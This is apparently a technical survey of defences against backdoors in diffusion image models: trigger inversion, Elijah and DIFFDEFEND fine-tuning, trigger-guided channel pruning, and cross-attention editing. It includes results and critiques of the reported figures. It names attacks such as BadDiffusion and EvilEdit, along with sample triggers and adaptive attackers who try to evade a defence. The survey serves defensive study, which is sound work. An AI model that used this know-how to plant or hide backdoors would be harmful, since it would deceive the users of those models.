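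Diff-Cleanse looks only at the outputs, but similar outputs are much weaker evidence of a backdoor when the model is given a prompt. An ordinary prompt also makes images alike; for example, any two pictures of a red square on a white background will look similar. And a backdoor that swaps dogs for cats still produces varied images of cats.

Text triggers are difficult to reconstruct by gradient descent because tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel can be changed from 0.31 to 0.32. A defender could optimise the prompt's embedding, which is continuous, but the resulting vector might not match any prompt that a user could type. Searching the tokens directly is a huge task because CLIP's text encoder has about 49,000 of them, which allows more than 100 trillion three-token phrases.

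Work on language models gives some idea of how hard it is to reconstruct a trigger. In the tests in *CSO-LLM* (2026), a method designed for discrete tokens was by far the best at recovering triggers. Several other methods recovered the single token "mb" from some models but not others, and they fell furthest behind the best method on the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously".

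## Fine-tuning the model against the reconstructed trigger

A defender who has reconstructed a noise trigger can add it to any number of noise samples and train the model on the resulting inputs, which activate the backdoor. In its second half, Elijah, the framework of An and colleagues, does this by fine-tuning the network until it responds to triggered noise as it already responds to ordinary noise. The later framework DIFFDEFEND uses almost the same procedure.

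### Why clean images alone leave the backdoor in place

Continuing ordinary training on clean images, without the trigger, takes less compute but did not remove the backdoor from three BadDiffusion models that An and colleagues tested. They used 10% of the clean training data, and the ASR stayed close to 1 throughout. On the same models, their full method reduced it to zero within five epochs (passes through the repair data).

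This failure makes sense because the noise in clean training has mean zero, so the network practically never receives an input containing the trigger, and the loss does not penalise its response to one. The backdoored model also already fits clean images well, which leaves little error to correct. Clean training might still overwrite the backdoor by accident, but it did not in these models.

Zhai and colleagues saw the same thing with a text trigger. They planted a BadT2I backdoor whose target was a patch and then fine-tuned the model in three ways. After 10,000 steps of normal fine-tuning, the MSE between the output and the target was still only 0.068, so the backdoor had survived. When they inserted the trigger at random positions in some of the fine-tuning prompts, the backdoor weakened gradually. When they inserted it at the start of the prompt, its position during the attack, the MSE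 soon rose to the level of a clean model. The backdoor thus disappeared fastest when the repair data contained the trigger as the model had learned it, but someone repairing a noise-triggered model has only a reconstruction of the trigger.

### Elijah's three losses

Let $M_\theta$ be the network under repair and $\tau$ the reconstructed trigger. The natural first idea is to minimise the difference between the network's predictions with and without the trigger:

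$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big\|M_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)-M_\theta(\epsilon,\,T)\big\|$$

Both terms use the same noise sample $\epsilon$. An and colleagues use only step $T$, as in the inversion. In a BadDiffusion model, the two predictions initially differ by about half the trigger, and the loss pushes that difference towards zero.

The trouble is that either prediction can move. The network could learn to treat triggered noise as ordinary, which is the aim, or it could learn to treat ordinary noise as triggered, which would spread the backdoor to every image. Both reduce the loss equally. An and colleagues therefore copy the model before the repair, freeze the copy's weights and use its predictions as the standard. With $M_f$ for the frozen copy, the first loss becomes

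$$L_{rb}=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big\|M_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)-M_f(\epsilon,\,T)\big\|$$

Because the copy is frozen, only the triggered prediction can now change. The copy contains the same backdoor, but this is harmless because it only receives noise without the trigger. Blocking the gradient through the second term of the original loss would not be enough, because the network uses the same weights for both kinds of input and the target would still drift slightly with each update. An and colleagues justify the copy with similar reasoning but do not report an experiment without the copy.

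The first loss places no constraint on what the repaired network does with ordinary noise. Suppose that the network learned to subtract half the trigger from every prediction. Its triggered predictions would then be correct and $L_{rb}$ would be near zero, but its clean predictions would be wrong by half the trigger. The second loss rules this out by holding the clean predictions in place:

$$L_{mc}=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big\|M_\theta(\epsilon,\,T)-M_f(\epsilon,\,T)\big\|$$

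This loss starts at zero because the two networks are identical, and it takes effect only once the first loss has begun to change the weights. An and colleagues don't test its contribution separately. The nearest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who prune the model and then fine-tune it. When they added a similar loss to keep the model's predictions close to those of the unpruned model, the average rise in FID fell from about 5.3 points to 3.4, with the same drop in ASR.

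These two losses disable the attacker's trigger within 20 updates. But when An and colleagues ran the inversion again, they found a second trigger that still produced the target. They considered training for longer, but expected that many more updates would damage normal generation. This worry is reasonable because both losses apply only to step $T$ and don't protect the other 999 steps, in which a DDPM forms nearly all of the image.

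The third loss, $L_{dm}$, is the ordinary training loss for diffusion models, computed on clean images at randomly chosen steps. On its own, this is the clean fine-tuning that left the ASR near 1. In combination with the others, it keeps the network able to denoise at every step while the first loss removes the response to the trigger. Elijah adds the three with equal weight, $L_{rb}+L_{mc}+L_{dm}$, and the repair runs as follows:

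1. Copy the backdoored model and freeze the copy.
2. Take a batch of clean images, and draw a batch of Gaussian noise for step $T$.
3. Run the model under repair on the noise, and again on the noise plus $\tau$. Run the frozen copy on the noise alone.
4. Compute $L_{rb}$ and $L_{mc}$ from these predictions and $L_{dm}$ from the clean images, and add them.
5. Update the weights of the model under repair, leaving $\tau$ and the copy unchanged.
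6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of epochs is complete.

It is a little surprising that a loss at a single step can disable the backdoor. In the usual DDPM schedule, $\beta_T$ is 0.02, so the first denoising step subtracts only about a fiftieth of the predicted noise. A correct prediction at step $T$ therefore leaves the trigger almost intact in the input to step $T-1$, and the repair works only if the change carries over to later steps. This is plausible because the network uses the same weights at every step and represents neighbouring step numbers similarly, but An and colleagues don't examine whether it happens.

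### Results on 296 backdoored models

An and colleagues evaluated Elijah on 296 models backdoored by three attacks, BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, with 13 samplers. On average, ASR fell by 99% and FID rose by 3% relative to the backdoored model's own scores.

The table gives averages for each group of models. The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how closely the triggered output resembles the target, so a fall in SSIM is further evidence that the backdoor is gone. A noise conditional score network (NCSN) is an older type of diffusion model. ODE stands for ordinary differential equation.

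| Attack | Model or sampler, training images | Change in ASR | Change in SSIM | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, faces | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −0.96 | +0.04 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −0.96 | +0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.90 | +0.17 |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, faces | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.31 |
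| VillanDiffusion | ODE samplers, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.17 |

The drop in ASR is consistent, and only the NCSN models kept a trace of the backdoor. The effect on image quality varies much more. The average 3% rise in FID is an unweighted mean of the seven rows, including the latent diffusion models, whose FID improved by 31%. Without them, the mean rise is about 8.5%. An and colleagues don't explain the improvement, but it is measured against the backdoored models, so the attack may have damaged normal generation and the repair may have restored some of it.

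They suggest two causes for the larger rises. The face DDPMs are bigger and work with larger noise images, while the NCSN and ODE models may be more sensitive to training on a small dataset. The ODE figure averages 11 samplers. DDIM had the smallest rise, at 14%, and PNDM and Heun had the largest, both at 25%. The other eight were all at 15%, so they add little independent evidence.

FID also varied within a single attack. In a separate test, An and colleagues repaired seven BadDiffusion models trained with between 5% and 90% of the data poisoned. The repair removed the backdoor from all seven, but the change in FID ranged from −11% to +20%, with no trend as the poisoning rate rose. The repair also removed every backdoor planted with TrojDiff using white-square triggers from 3×3 to 9×9 pixels, and FID rose by 2% to 11%, with no relation to trigger size. Part of this variation is probably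 sampling error, so differences of a few per cent between rows of the table mean little. An and colleagues repaired each model once and computed each FID from 2,048 images, because generating that many with an NCSN model took more than two hours.

An and colleagues report near-complete backdoor removal from VillanDiffusion models using Elijah's trigger inversion, which is hard to reconcile with the tests of Jiang and colleagues, where triggers reconstructed by the same method rarely worked against VillanDiffusion. The inversion may have worked better in An and colleagues' experiments, or the repair may not need a working trigger. A network trained not to respond to one shift in the mean of its input may also stop responding to others, including the attacker's.

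Jiang and colleagues also describe Elijah's removal as limited to fixed-image targets. The three losses don't use the target, so in principle they should apply equally to a backdoor that produces varied pictures of horses. The limit seems to come from Elijah's detection step, which looks for near-identical outputs. An and colleagues extend the method to one other task, inpainting, where the model fills in a masked part of an image. They report that it removed the backdoor and left the model almost as good at inpainting as before, but they give no figures.

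How long to train depends on the attack. In an independent re-test of Elijah that gave weaker results, Lin and colleagues trained for 11 epochs against BadDiffusion, 50 against VillanDiffusion on a DDPM and 500 against TrojDiff. Someone who doesn't know which attack was used would have to judge progress by what the model still generates when given the reconstructed trigger. In An and colleagues' own tests, attackers who knew how Elijah works could not plant a working backdoor that evaded it.

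### Real and synthetic repair images

The ordinary training loss requires clean images. A repairer who has no training data can generate them with the backdoored model. This isn't possible when repairing a backdoored classifier, because classifiers produce labels instead of images.

An and colleagues repaired three BadDiffusion models with either 10% of the real data or the same number of synthetic images, and plotted the scores over the course of each repair. The ASR curves coincided, as did the SSIM curves, and FID followed a similar path with either kind of data. Jiang and colleagues also found synthetic images competitive with real ones in their pruning-based repair, for which they generated 6,000 images per CIFAR-10 model and 3,000 per high-resolution face model.

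The clean images are there to preserve abilities the model already has, and the model's own outputs are a fair sample of those abilities. These outputs can't restore abilities it has lost, however, and they take time to generate. At the speed An and colleagues report for NCSN models, generating 5,000 images would take about five hours on one GPU.

### DIFFDEFEND's purification stage

DIFFDEFEND, from *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling*, has a removal stage that its authors call distribution-guided purification. Its loss is

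$$\begin{aligned}L={}&\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\|M_\theta(\epsilon+\tau)-M_f(\epsilon)\|^2\\&+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\|M_\theta(\epsilon)-M_f(\epsilon)\|^2+\beta L_{dm}\end{aligned}$$

with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. These are Elijah's three losses, with the first two squared and the third given a tenth of the weight. The paper calls $M_f$ a "clean reference model", but it is an exact copy of the suspect model, as in Elijah. The main addition is the trigger, which comes from DIFFDEFEND's inversion over several denoising steps instead of one. The repair itself takes 20 iterations and about two minutes on an A6000 GPU.

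Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that the backdoor is gone if the first loss reaches zero, but the proof shows only that the network then treats noise plus the reconstructed trigger like clean noise. The attacker's trigger usually differs somewhat from the reconstructed one. The loss also uses only pure noise as input, so it doesn't directly measure how the network handles the partly denoised images of later steps.

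Elijah's removal stage can maintain image quality without real data, as An and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data show. Yang and colleagues say that DIFFDEFEND doesn't need real data, but mistakenly say that Elijah does. DIFFDEFEND can use generated images in the same way. Its published algorithm also allows the repairer to supply no images, in which case it omits the ordinary training loss. The remaining losses are essentially Elijah's first two, and An and colleagues found a second working trigger after 20 updates with those two. Yang and colleagues don't report repeating the inversion after their repair.

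Yang and colleagues report relative changes in ASR of −0.99 for BadDiffusion, −0.98 for TrojDiff and −0.97 for VillanDiffusion, with FID rising by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02 points. Elijah's figures look similar, but its FID changes are proportions. Yang and colleagues give an FID of 3.12 for their repaired models, so a rise of 0.03 points is about 1%.

They also compare three repairs directly:

| Repair | ASR afterwards | FID afterwards |
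|---|---|---|
| DIFFDEFEND | 0.02 | 3.12 |
| Elijah | 0.13 | 3.18 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 0.28 | 3.45 |

DIFFDEFEND performs best on both measures, but the comparison calls for caution for several reasons. Direct fine-tuning left an ASR of 0.28 here but close to 1 in An and colleagues' experiments, and Elijah did worse here than in its own evaluation. Yang and colleagues don't explain either difference or say which models the comparison covers. They report that DIFFDEFEND's advantage in FID change is 0.08 over Elijah and 0.12 over direct fine-tuning, but the FID scores in the table differ by 0.06 and 0.33. If all three repairs started from the same models, those numbers should agree. The printed formula for the change in ASR also divides by the score after the repair, which would give about −49 for a fall from 1 to 0.02. The reported values make sense only if the divisor is the score before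 the repair.

Yang and colleagues report 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, the same numbers as in the Elijah evaluation, which suggests that they reused those models. But they describe poisoning rates of 5% to 30%, while An and colleagues used rates up to 90%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower ASR mainly to their more accurate trigger. This is plausible, but they changed the trigger and the loss weighting at the same time. Running Elijah's original losses with DIFFDEFEND's trigger would separate the two effects, but they don't report that experiment.

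## Pruning channels, neurons and attention heads

Pruning removes a few parts of a network, in the hope that the backdoor depends on a small set of units that normal generation doesn't need. Fine-tuning instead adjusts all of the network's weights a little.

A neuron computes one number from the outputs of the previous layer. Convolutional layers make up much of a U-Net, and their corresponding unit is the channel. A channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image and outputs a grid of numbers. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own slice of the query, key and value matrices.

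The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers found neurons that respond strongly to triggered images and barely respond to clean ones. Lin and colleagues looked for such neurons in diffusion models by measuring activations with and without the trigger. In a BadDiffusion model, some neurons in the first three convolutional layers were much more active when the trigger was present, mainly at the start of sampling. In a Stable Diffusion model with a DreamBooth backdoor, no small group stood out as clearly, although the differences grew as denoising went on. The evidence for a small set of backdoor units is therefore stronger for noise triggers than for text triggers, but it comes from plots of a few layers.

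### Early attempts with adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang designed adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) for classifiers in 2021. It searches for small changes to the neurons' weights that most reduce the classifier's accuracy. These changes tend to make a backdoored classifier assign the attacker's label to every input, and ANP prunes the neurons most sensitive to the changes.

In BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues used only the first half of this method, to detect backdoors. They perturbed the weights of backdoored DDPMs and measured how closely the resulting images matched the target. They did not prune the models, so the experiment gives no ASR for a repaired model.

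ANP was unstable even as a detector. Scaling the perturbations relative to the weights, as Wu and Wang had done, made the gradients explode, so Chou and colleagues limited the perturbations' absolute size instead. They also had to replace the optimiser. With 5% of the training data poisoned and a learning rate of 0.0001, the MSE between the images and the target fell to 0.030 by the third epoch, then rose to 0.106 by the fifth as the images collapsed to black. Doubling the learning rate made the MSE rise from the start. The best result in any setting was an MSE of 0.013, whereas the real trigger gives an MSE below 0.001 in models with at least 20% of the data poisoned. A defender also couldn't identify that best result without the true target, which they don't have.

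Pruning may damage a DDPM more than a classifier partly because a classifier runs once and only has to choose among a few labels, while a DDPM runs 1,000 times on its own output. Small errors from perturbed weights can therefore build up until the image is unrecognisable.

Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, later found ANP ineffective against their attack. Elijah and clean fine-tuning also failed, so the failure is not specific to pruning.

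### How Diff-Cleanse chooses channels

Diff-Cleanse, the framework of Jiang and colleagues, chooses which channels to prune using the trigger reconstructed in its first stage. The assumption is that channels activated by this reconstruction also respond to the attacker's original trigger.

To score a channel, one estimates how much the training loss would change without it. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the weight times its gradient, so a single backward pass can score every channel at once. For channel $i$ with weights $\theta_{ik}$, the score is

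$$\mathcal{I}(\theta_i)=\sum_k\Big|\,\theta_{ik}\sum_{t>950}\nabla_{\theta_{ik}}\mathcal{L}_t\Big|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the ordinary denoising loss at step $t$. Jiang and colleagues compute the score once for clean inputs and once for inputs carrying the trigger, and subtract:

1. Take a batch of 16 clean images and add noise to them for the steps above 950.
2. Make a triggered copy of each noisy image by adding the reconstructed trigger $\tau$, with a strength that grows linearly with $t$ and reaches 1 at step $T$.
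3. Run the network on both sets and add up the gradients over the steps, without changing any weights.
4. Compute each channel's triggered score minus its clean score.
5. In every layer, remove the 1% to 2% of channels with the largest difference.
6. Fine-tune the smaller network.

The defender doesn't know the attacker's target, but this hardly matters at such late steps because almost nothing of any image remains. The choice of 950 is not critical either, since the ASR fell to zero for all three attacks at every other threshold Jiang and colleagues tried.

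When Jiang and colleagues set trigger-sensitive channels to zero instead of removing them from the network, the backdoor often came back during fine-tuning. In one model, the target even began to appear in images generated from ordinary noise. The backdoor probably returned because fine-tuning can still update the zeroed weights. The researchers also found that pruning only the deep layers, a common choice for classifiers, required a different pruning rate for each attack.

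### Fine-tuning towards the unpruned model

Fine-tuning is meant to restore image quality. With $\theta'$ for the pruned network and $\theta$ for a frozen copy of the unpruned one, the loss is

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t)\|^2+\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t)\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on clean images, and the second trains the pruned network to match the original network's predictions. Unlike Elijah's loss, this one does not involve the trigger, so pruning alone has to remove the backdoor.

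In each of the eight groups of models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the second term made the rise in FID 28% to 44% smaller without changing the drop in ASR. The largest reduction was for latent diffusion models, where FID rose by 3.03 points instead of 5.41. One likely reason is that a network can't recover the exact noise $\epsilon$ from a noisy image, so each training example gives an unreliable target, whereas the original network's prediction is already close to the average of the possible noise values. This matters most when there are only a few thousand training images.

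On one V100 graphics card, repairing a CIFAR-10 model takes about a minute for scoring and pruning and about 40 minutes for the 40 epochs of fine-tuning, while training a backdoored model takes 18 to 51 hours.

### Results by attack

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with Diff-Pruning, which Fang, Ma and Wang developed to make diffusion models smaller. Diff-Pruning removes the channels that contribute least to clean generation and does not use a trigger. In the table below, FID changes are in points, and each row is an average over models of one type. The two methods had identical ASRs, so they share a column.

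| Attack | Model or sampler, training images | Change in ASR | Change in FID, Diff-Pruning | Change in FID, Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | +8.37 | +3.50 |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, faces | −1.00 | +8.03 | +3.14 |
| VillanDiffusion | ODE samplers, CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | +4.38 | +2.76 |
| VillanDiffusion | ODE samplers, faces | −0.93 | +6.82 | +3.99 |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | −0.94 | +7.89 | +3.62 |
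| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, faces | −0.96 | +6.45 | +3.83 |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | +6.44 | +4.05 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | −0.91 | +8.49 | +2.84 |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, faces | −0.89 | +5.51 | +3.16 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, faces | −0.78 | +7.02 | +3.95 |

The smaller drops in ASR may reflect attacks that succeeded less often to begin with, rather than backdoors that partly survived. If both methods brought the ASR down to its floor, each drop would equal the attack's original success rate, which would also explain why the two methods agree in every row. The TrojDiff rows include backdoors whose target is a whole class of images.

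This success partly reflects the experiment's design, because Jiang and colleagues chose the smallest pruning rate that eliminated the backdoor. The amount each method had to prune is more informative. Diff-Pruning needed to remove 5% to 13% of the channels in each layer, and at 2% it left the backdoor largely intact. Using the trigger to choose channels therefore made the cut several times smaller and reduced the average rise in FID from 6.9 points to 3.5.

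A rise of 3.5 points is still considerable. Chou and colleagues measured FIDs of about 7.4 for their backdoored face models, so an increase of 3.14 would be more than 40%. An and colleagues reported a 10% rise when they repaired BadDiffusion face models with Elijah. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different numbers of images to compute FID, and Jiang and colleagues did not run Elijah's removal stage on their models. Still, it suggests that pruning reduces image quality more than fine-tuning alone when the reconstructed trigger is good.

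Pruning may have the advantage when the trigger is poorly reconstructed. Jiang and colleagues pruned models using reconstructed triggers of varying effectiveness, including some that made few of the generated images alike. When they tested the pruned models with the attacker's real trigger, the ASR was close to zero even for the weak reconstructions. This is plausible because a pattern can activate many of the right channels without being strong enough to steer the whole sampling process to the target. However, the experiment didn't include a random pattern as a control, so it doesn't show how closely a reconstructed trigger must resemble the real one for pruning to work.

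Diff-Cleanse also tests an attacker who anticipates the defence and trains the model to reduce the difference in activations between clean and triggered noise. The defence still removed the backdoor, but FID rose by 3 to 4 points, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary attack. However, the appendix defines that difference on the model's outputs, so an attacker who matched the activations of individual channels would be a harder test.

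### Neurons in text-to-image models

Diff-Cleanse deals only with models that take no prompt. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, an attack paper, tests pruning directly on a backdoored text-to-image model. It applies simple pruning, modelled on a 2018 defence for classifiers, to a Stable Diffusion v1.5 model whose backdoor is triggered by a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed string.

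| Share pruned | ASR | Clean FID | CLIP score, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.83 | 25.32 |
| 10% | 98% | 27.06 | 24.49 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.26 | 23.23 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.52 | 21.89 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.53 | 17.36 |
| 70% | 0% | 35.46 | 20.58 |
| 90% | 0% | 64.48 | 16.42 |

Pruning the first 10% raises FID by more than 3 points and barely lowers the ASR. When the ASR reaches zero, FID has doubled and the model follows ordinary prompts poorly, so the attack may be failing partly because the model can no longer draw the target. The paper doesn't explain why image quality is better at 70% than at 50%. It also reports no fine-tuning after pruning, the step that restores quality in Diff-Cleanse. The test is therefore stronger evidence against crude pruning than against pruning guided by a trigger.

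A more selective method exists for ordinary concepts. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, remove a style or object from Stable Diffusion v1.5 without any training. They work on the feed-forward layers, which follow the attention layers in each block of the U-Net, and what they call a neuron is a single weight. They run the model on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and score each weight by

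$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\|h_j\|_2$$

where $h_j$ collects the values that reach the weight over all the prompts in a set. A weight is "skilled" if its score is among the highest in its row for the Van Gogh prompts and is also higher than its score for the plain prompts. Chavhan and colleagues collect the skilled weights from the early denoising steps, usually the first 10 of 50, and set them all to zero. These are less than 3% of the weights in the layers they prune and about 0.12% of the whole model.

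Removing an artist's style raised FID on MS-COCO captions from 14.5 to 16.9 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 29.9, averaged over five artists. In tests of object removal, a classifier recognised the erased object in only 1.8% of images on average, and the objects meant to be kept in 80.4%. But erasing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed a few related breeds.

Chavhan and colleagues did not test the method on backdoors. Someone who knew a text trigger could try it by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. But if the trigger turns cats into zebras, the comparison may well identify the weights used to generate zebras. Pruning those would prevent the model from generating zebras in normal use while leaving the link between trigger and target in place.

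### Attention heads

No published study appears to have removed a backdoor from a diffusion model by pruning attention heads. The evidence that heads can matter comes from language models. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), switching off heads with abnormal attention patterns in backdoored text classifiers improved accuracy on film reviews containing the trigger by up to 22.29%. The paper uses this experiment to measure the heads' influence and states that it is not a proposed defence. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), replacing one head's attention with a uniform spread over the preceding tokens lowered the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2% when the head was in a layer critical to the backdoor.

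These results may not carry over to diffusion models. EvilEdit, for example, rewrites the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, and every head in those layers uses a slice of these matrices. If the edit affects all the slices, no small set of heads contains the backdoor, and pruning enough heads to remove it would also remove the prompt's influence on the image.

### How shared units turn into lost quality

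Pruning would not reduce image quality if the backdoor and normal generation used separate units, but the Diff-Pruning results suggest that they don't. Diff-Pruning removes the channels that normal generation uses least, so a backdoor confined to those channels should have disappeared early, yet it survived a 2% cut.

Removing a channel that serves both the trigger and clean images also damages clean images. Every later layer that uses the channel receives a changed input, and the error recurs throughout sampling because the network runs at every denoising step. Fine-tuning lets the remaining channels compensate for some of the loss. Diff-Cleanse's ranking does not exclude shared channels either, because it uses the difference between two scores. A channel that matters greatly to the trigger and moderately to clean images can rank above one that matters slightly to the trigger and not at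 all to clean images.

The most severe case on record is in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024), which attacks diffusion models that clean up images before a classifier sees them. The backdoored model turns a triggered image into one that the classifier gets wrong. With a clean diffusion model, the classifier was right about 89% of the time. Even with the full clean dataset, by the time ANP had pushed the ASR below 20%, accuracy on clean images had fallen below 25%. At a higher learning rate, the ASR was nearly zero, but accuracy was about 10%, equivalent to guessing among ten classes. The paper attributes this to the attack's training objective, which intertwines the backdoored and normal diffusion processes so closely that pruning one damages the other.

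## Editing the text encoder and the cross-attention weights

Someone who knows which word or character triggers a backdoor can change what that trigger means while leaving most of the model alone. The methods come from concept erasure, which stops a model from generating a particular object or artist's style. They need one text for the trigger and another for its new meaning, but no images, and a single edit takes between a few seconds and two minutes.

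### From a flagged prompt to a trigger token

In T2IShield, Zhongqi Wang and colleagues applied concept erasure to backdoors. T2IShield first flags prompts whose tokens have unusually similar attention maps. With the better of its two detectors, about one in five prompts flagged in VillanDiffusion models was harmless. Half of the test prompts contained a trigger, but triggers would be much rarer in real use, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged prompts. The next stage therefore has to discard harmless prompts as well as find the trigger in the others.

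It assumes that the half of the prompt containing the trigger will still produce the target on its own:

1. Generate an image from the whole prompt.
2. Cut the prompt in half and generate an image from the first half.
3. Compare this image with the original one, using CLIP's image encoder. If the similarity is above 0.85, keep the first half.
4. Otherwise, test the second half in the same way.
5. If neither half gives a similar image, treat the prompt as a false alarm and stop.
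6. Repeat from step 2 with the half that passed, until one token remains. Report that token as the trigger.

This takes about 39 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3080 graphics card. The F1 score of 86.4% comes from a test with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 ordinary prompts.

If the search misclassifies a triggered prompt as a false alarm, nobody edits the model and the backdoor stays. If it identifies the wrong token, the edit removes the meaning of a harmless word for every user and still leaves the backdoor in place. Zhongqi Wang and colleagues report that their repair disables 99% of triggered prompts, but this figure only covers triggers that the search has already located. They don't measure the damage from editing the wrong word. A repairer could lower that risk by running the search on several flagged prompts and editing only a token that it finds repeatedly, since one correct edit disables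 that trigger in every prompt.

Phrase triggers are a more basic problem because the search stops at a single token. In "a photo of a beautiful cat", which contains EvilEdit's trigger "beautiful cat", the search would narrow the prompt to those two words and then test each separately. Neither word should produce the zebra on its own, so the search would report a false alarm. Allowing a longer trigger would help only if none of the cuts split the phrase. Phrase triggers are now common in research. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests defences on "beautiful cat", "cool car" and the sentence "I like this photo.", and counts a trigger as recovered only if the defence identifies all of its tokens.

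### Solving for new key and value matrices

After identifying a trigger, T2IShield edits the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. It was tested with two editing methods, one of which is Unified Concept Editing (UCE). *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE to erase styles and objects and reduce bias. Like EvilEdit, UCE changes only the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$.

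Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices before the edit. The repairer makes a list $E$ of embeddings $c_i$ to change, each with a desired output $v_i^*$, and a list $P$ of embeddings $c_j$ whose outputs should stay as they are. To neutralise a trigger, $v^*$ is $W^{\text{old}}c_0$, where $c_0$ is the embedding of the empty prompt. The new matrix minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

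The first sum moves the trigger to its new output. The second is the preservation term, which penalises any change to the listed concepts. Because the expression is quadratic in $W$, one can find the minimum by setting its derivative to zero:

$$\sum_{i\in E}(Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^T+\sum_{j\in P}(W-W^{\text{old}})c_jc_j^T=0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side gives

$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^T+\sum_{j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^T\Big)A^{-1}$$

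$$A=\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^T+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^T$$

This solution is exact, so it needs no training loop. However, $A$ has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion v1. Gandikota and colleagues guarantee an inverse by also preserving every axis of the space, which adds $\lambda I$, a small multiple of the identity matrix, to $A$ and $\lambda W^{\text{old}}$ to the first bracket. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes this as a third term in the objective and points out that it also helps preserve other concepts. With no named concepts in $P$, the formula reduces to TIME, an earlier editing method.

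For a single trigger $c$, one can rearrange the solution to show what happens to any other embedding $u$:

$$Wu=W^{\text{old}}u+s(u)\,\big(v^*-W^{\text{old}}c\big),\qquad s(u)=c^TA^{-1}u$$

The bracketed term is the correction intended for the trigger, and $s(u)$ is the fraction of that correction applied to $u$. Ideally, $s(u)$ would be 1 for the trigger and 0 for everything else.

The repairer applies the same calculation to $W_k$ and $W_v$ in each cross-attention layer. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works in any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. It also notes that such edits vary in how well they isolate a concept from unrelated ones.

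### How the edit spreads in two dimensions

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and $W^{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, so each output initially equals its embedding. The trigger is $c=(1,0)$ and the preserved concept is $p=(0,1)$. A third concept, $u=(0.8,0.6)$, resembles the trigger but is listed neither for editing nor for preservation. The empty prompt's output is $v^*=(0,0.2)$.

Since $c$ and $p$ are at right angles and have length 1, $A$ is the identity matrix when $\lambda=0$, and the solution is

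$$W=v^*c^T+pp^T=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

As intended, the trigger now gives $(0,0.2)$ and the preserved concept still $(0,1)$. But the unlisted concept has changed from $(0.8,0.6)$ to $(0,0.76)$. Its share of the correction is $s(u)=0.8$, so it has lost everything it had in common with the trigger and now points the same way as the preserved concept.

The obvious remedy is to preserve $u$ too. That makes three demands on a matrix that can satisfy only two of them exactly in this space, and the solution is a compromise:

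| Concept | Before the edit | $u$ unlisted | $u$ preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger $c$ | (1, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (0.32, 0.14) |
| Preserved concept $p$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.95) |
| Similar concept $u$ | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.76) | (0.40, 0.68) |

Preserving $u$ halves the damage to it, but the trigger moves only 68% of the way to its new output, and $p$ shifts slightly. Leaving $P$ empty and relying on $\lambda$ is no better. At $\lambda=0.1$, the trigger receives 91% of the correction and $u$ receives 73%. Increasing $\lambda$ lowers both percentages in the same proportion, so it can't protect a neighbour without also weakening the correction to the trigger.

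With 768 dimensions, one edit can usually satisfy many constraints at once, but it can still measurably affect concepts it wasn't meant to change. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists' styles and then checked 100 artists who were neither erased nor explicitly preserved. Interference with those 100 almost disappeared only when they preserved at least 500 other artists. Erasing one artist while preserving 999 hardly affected ordinary prompts: FID was 14.37, compared with 14.49 for the original model, and the CLIP score was 31.35, compared with 31.32. But few of those prompts would have mentioned anything close to the erased artist, so these averages give little information about the effect on similar concepts.

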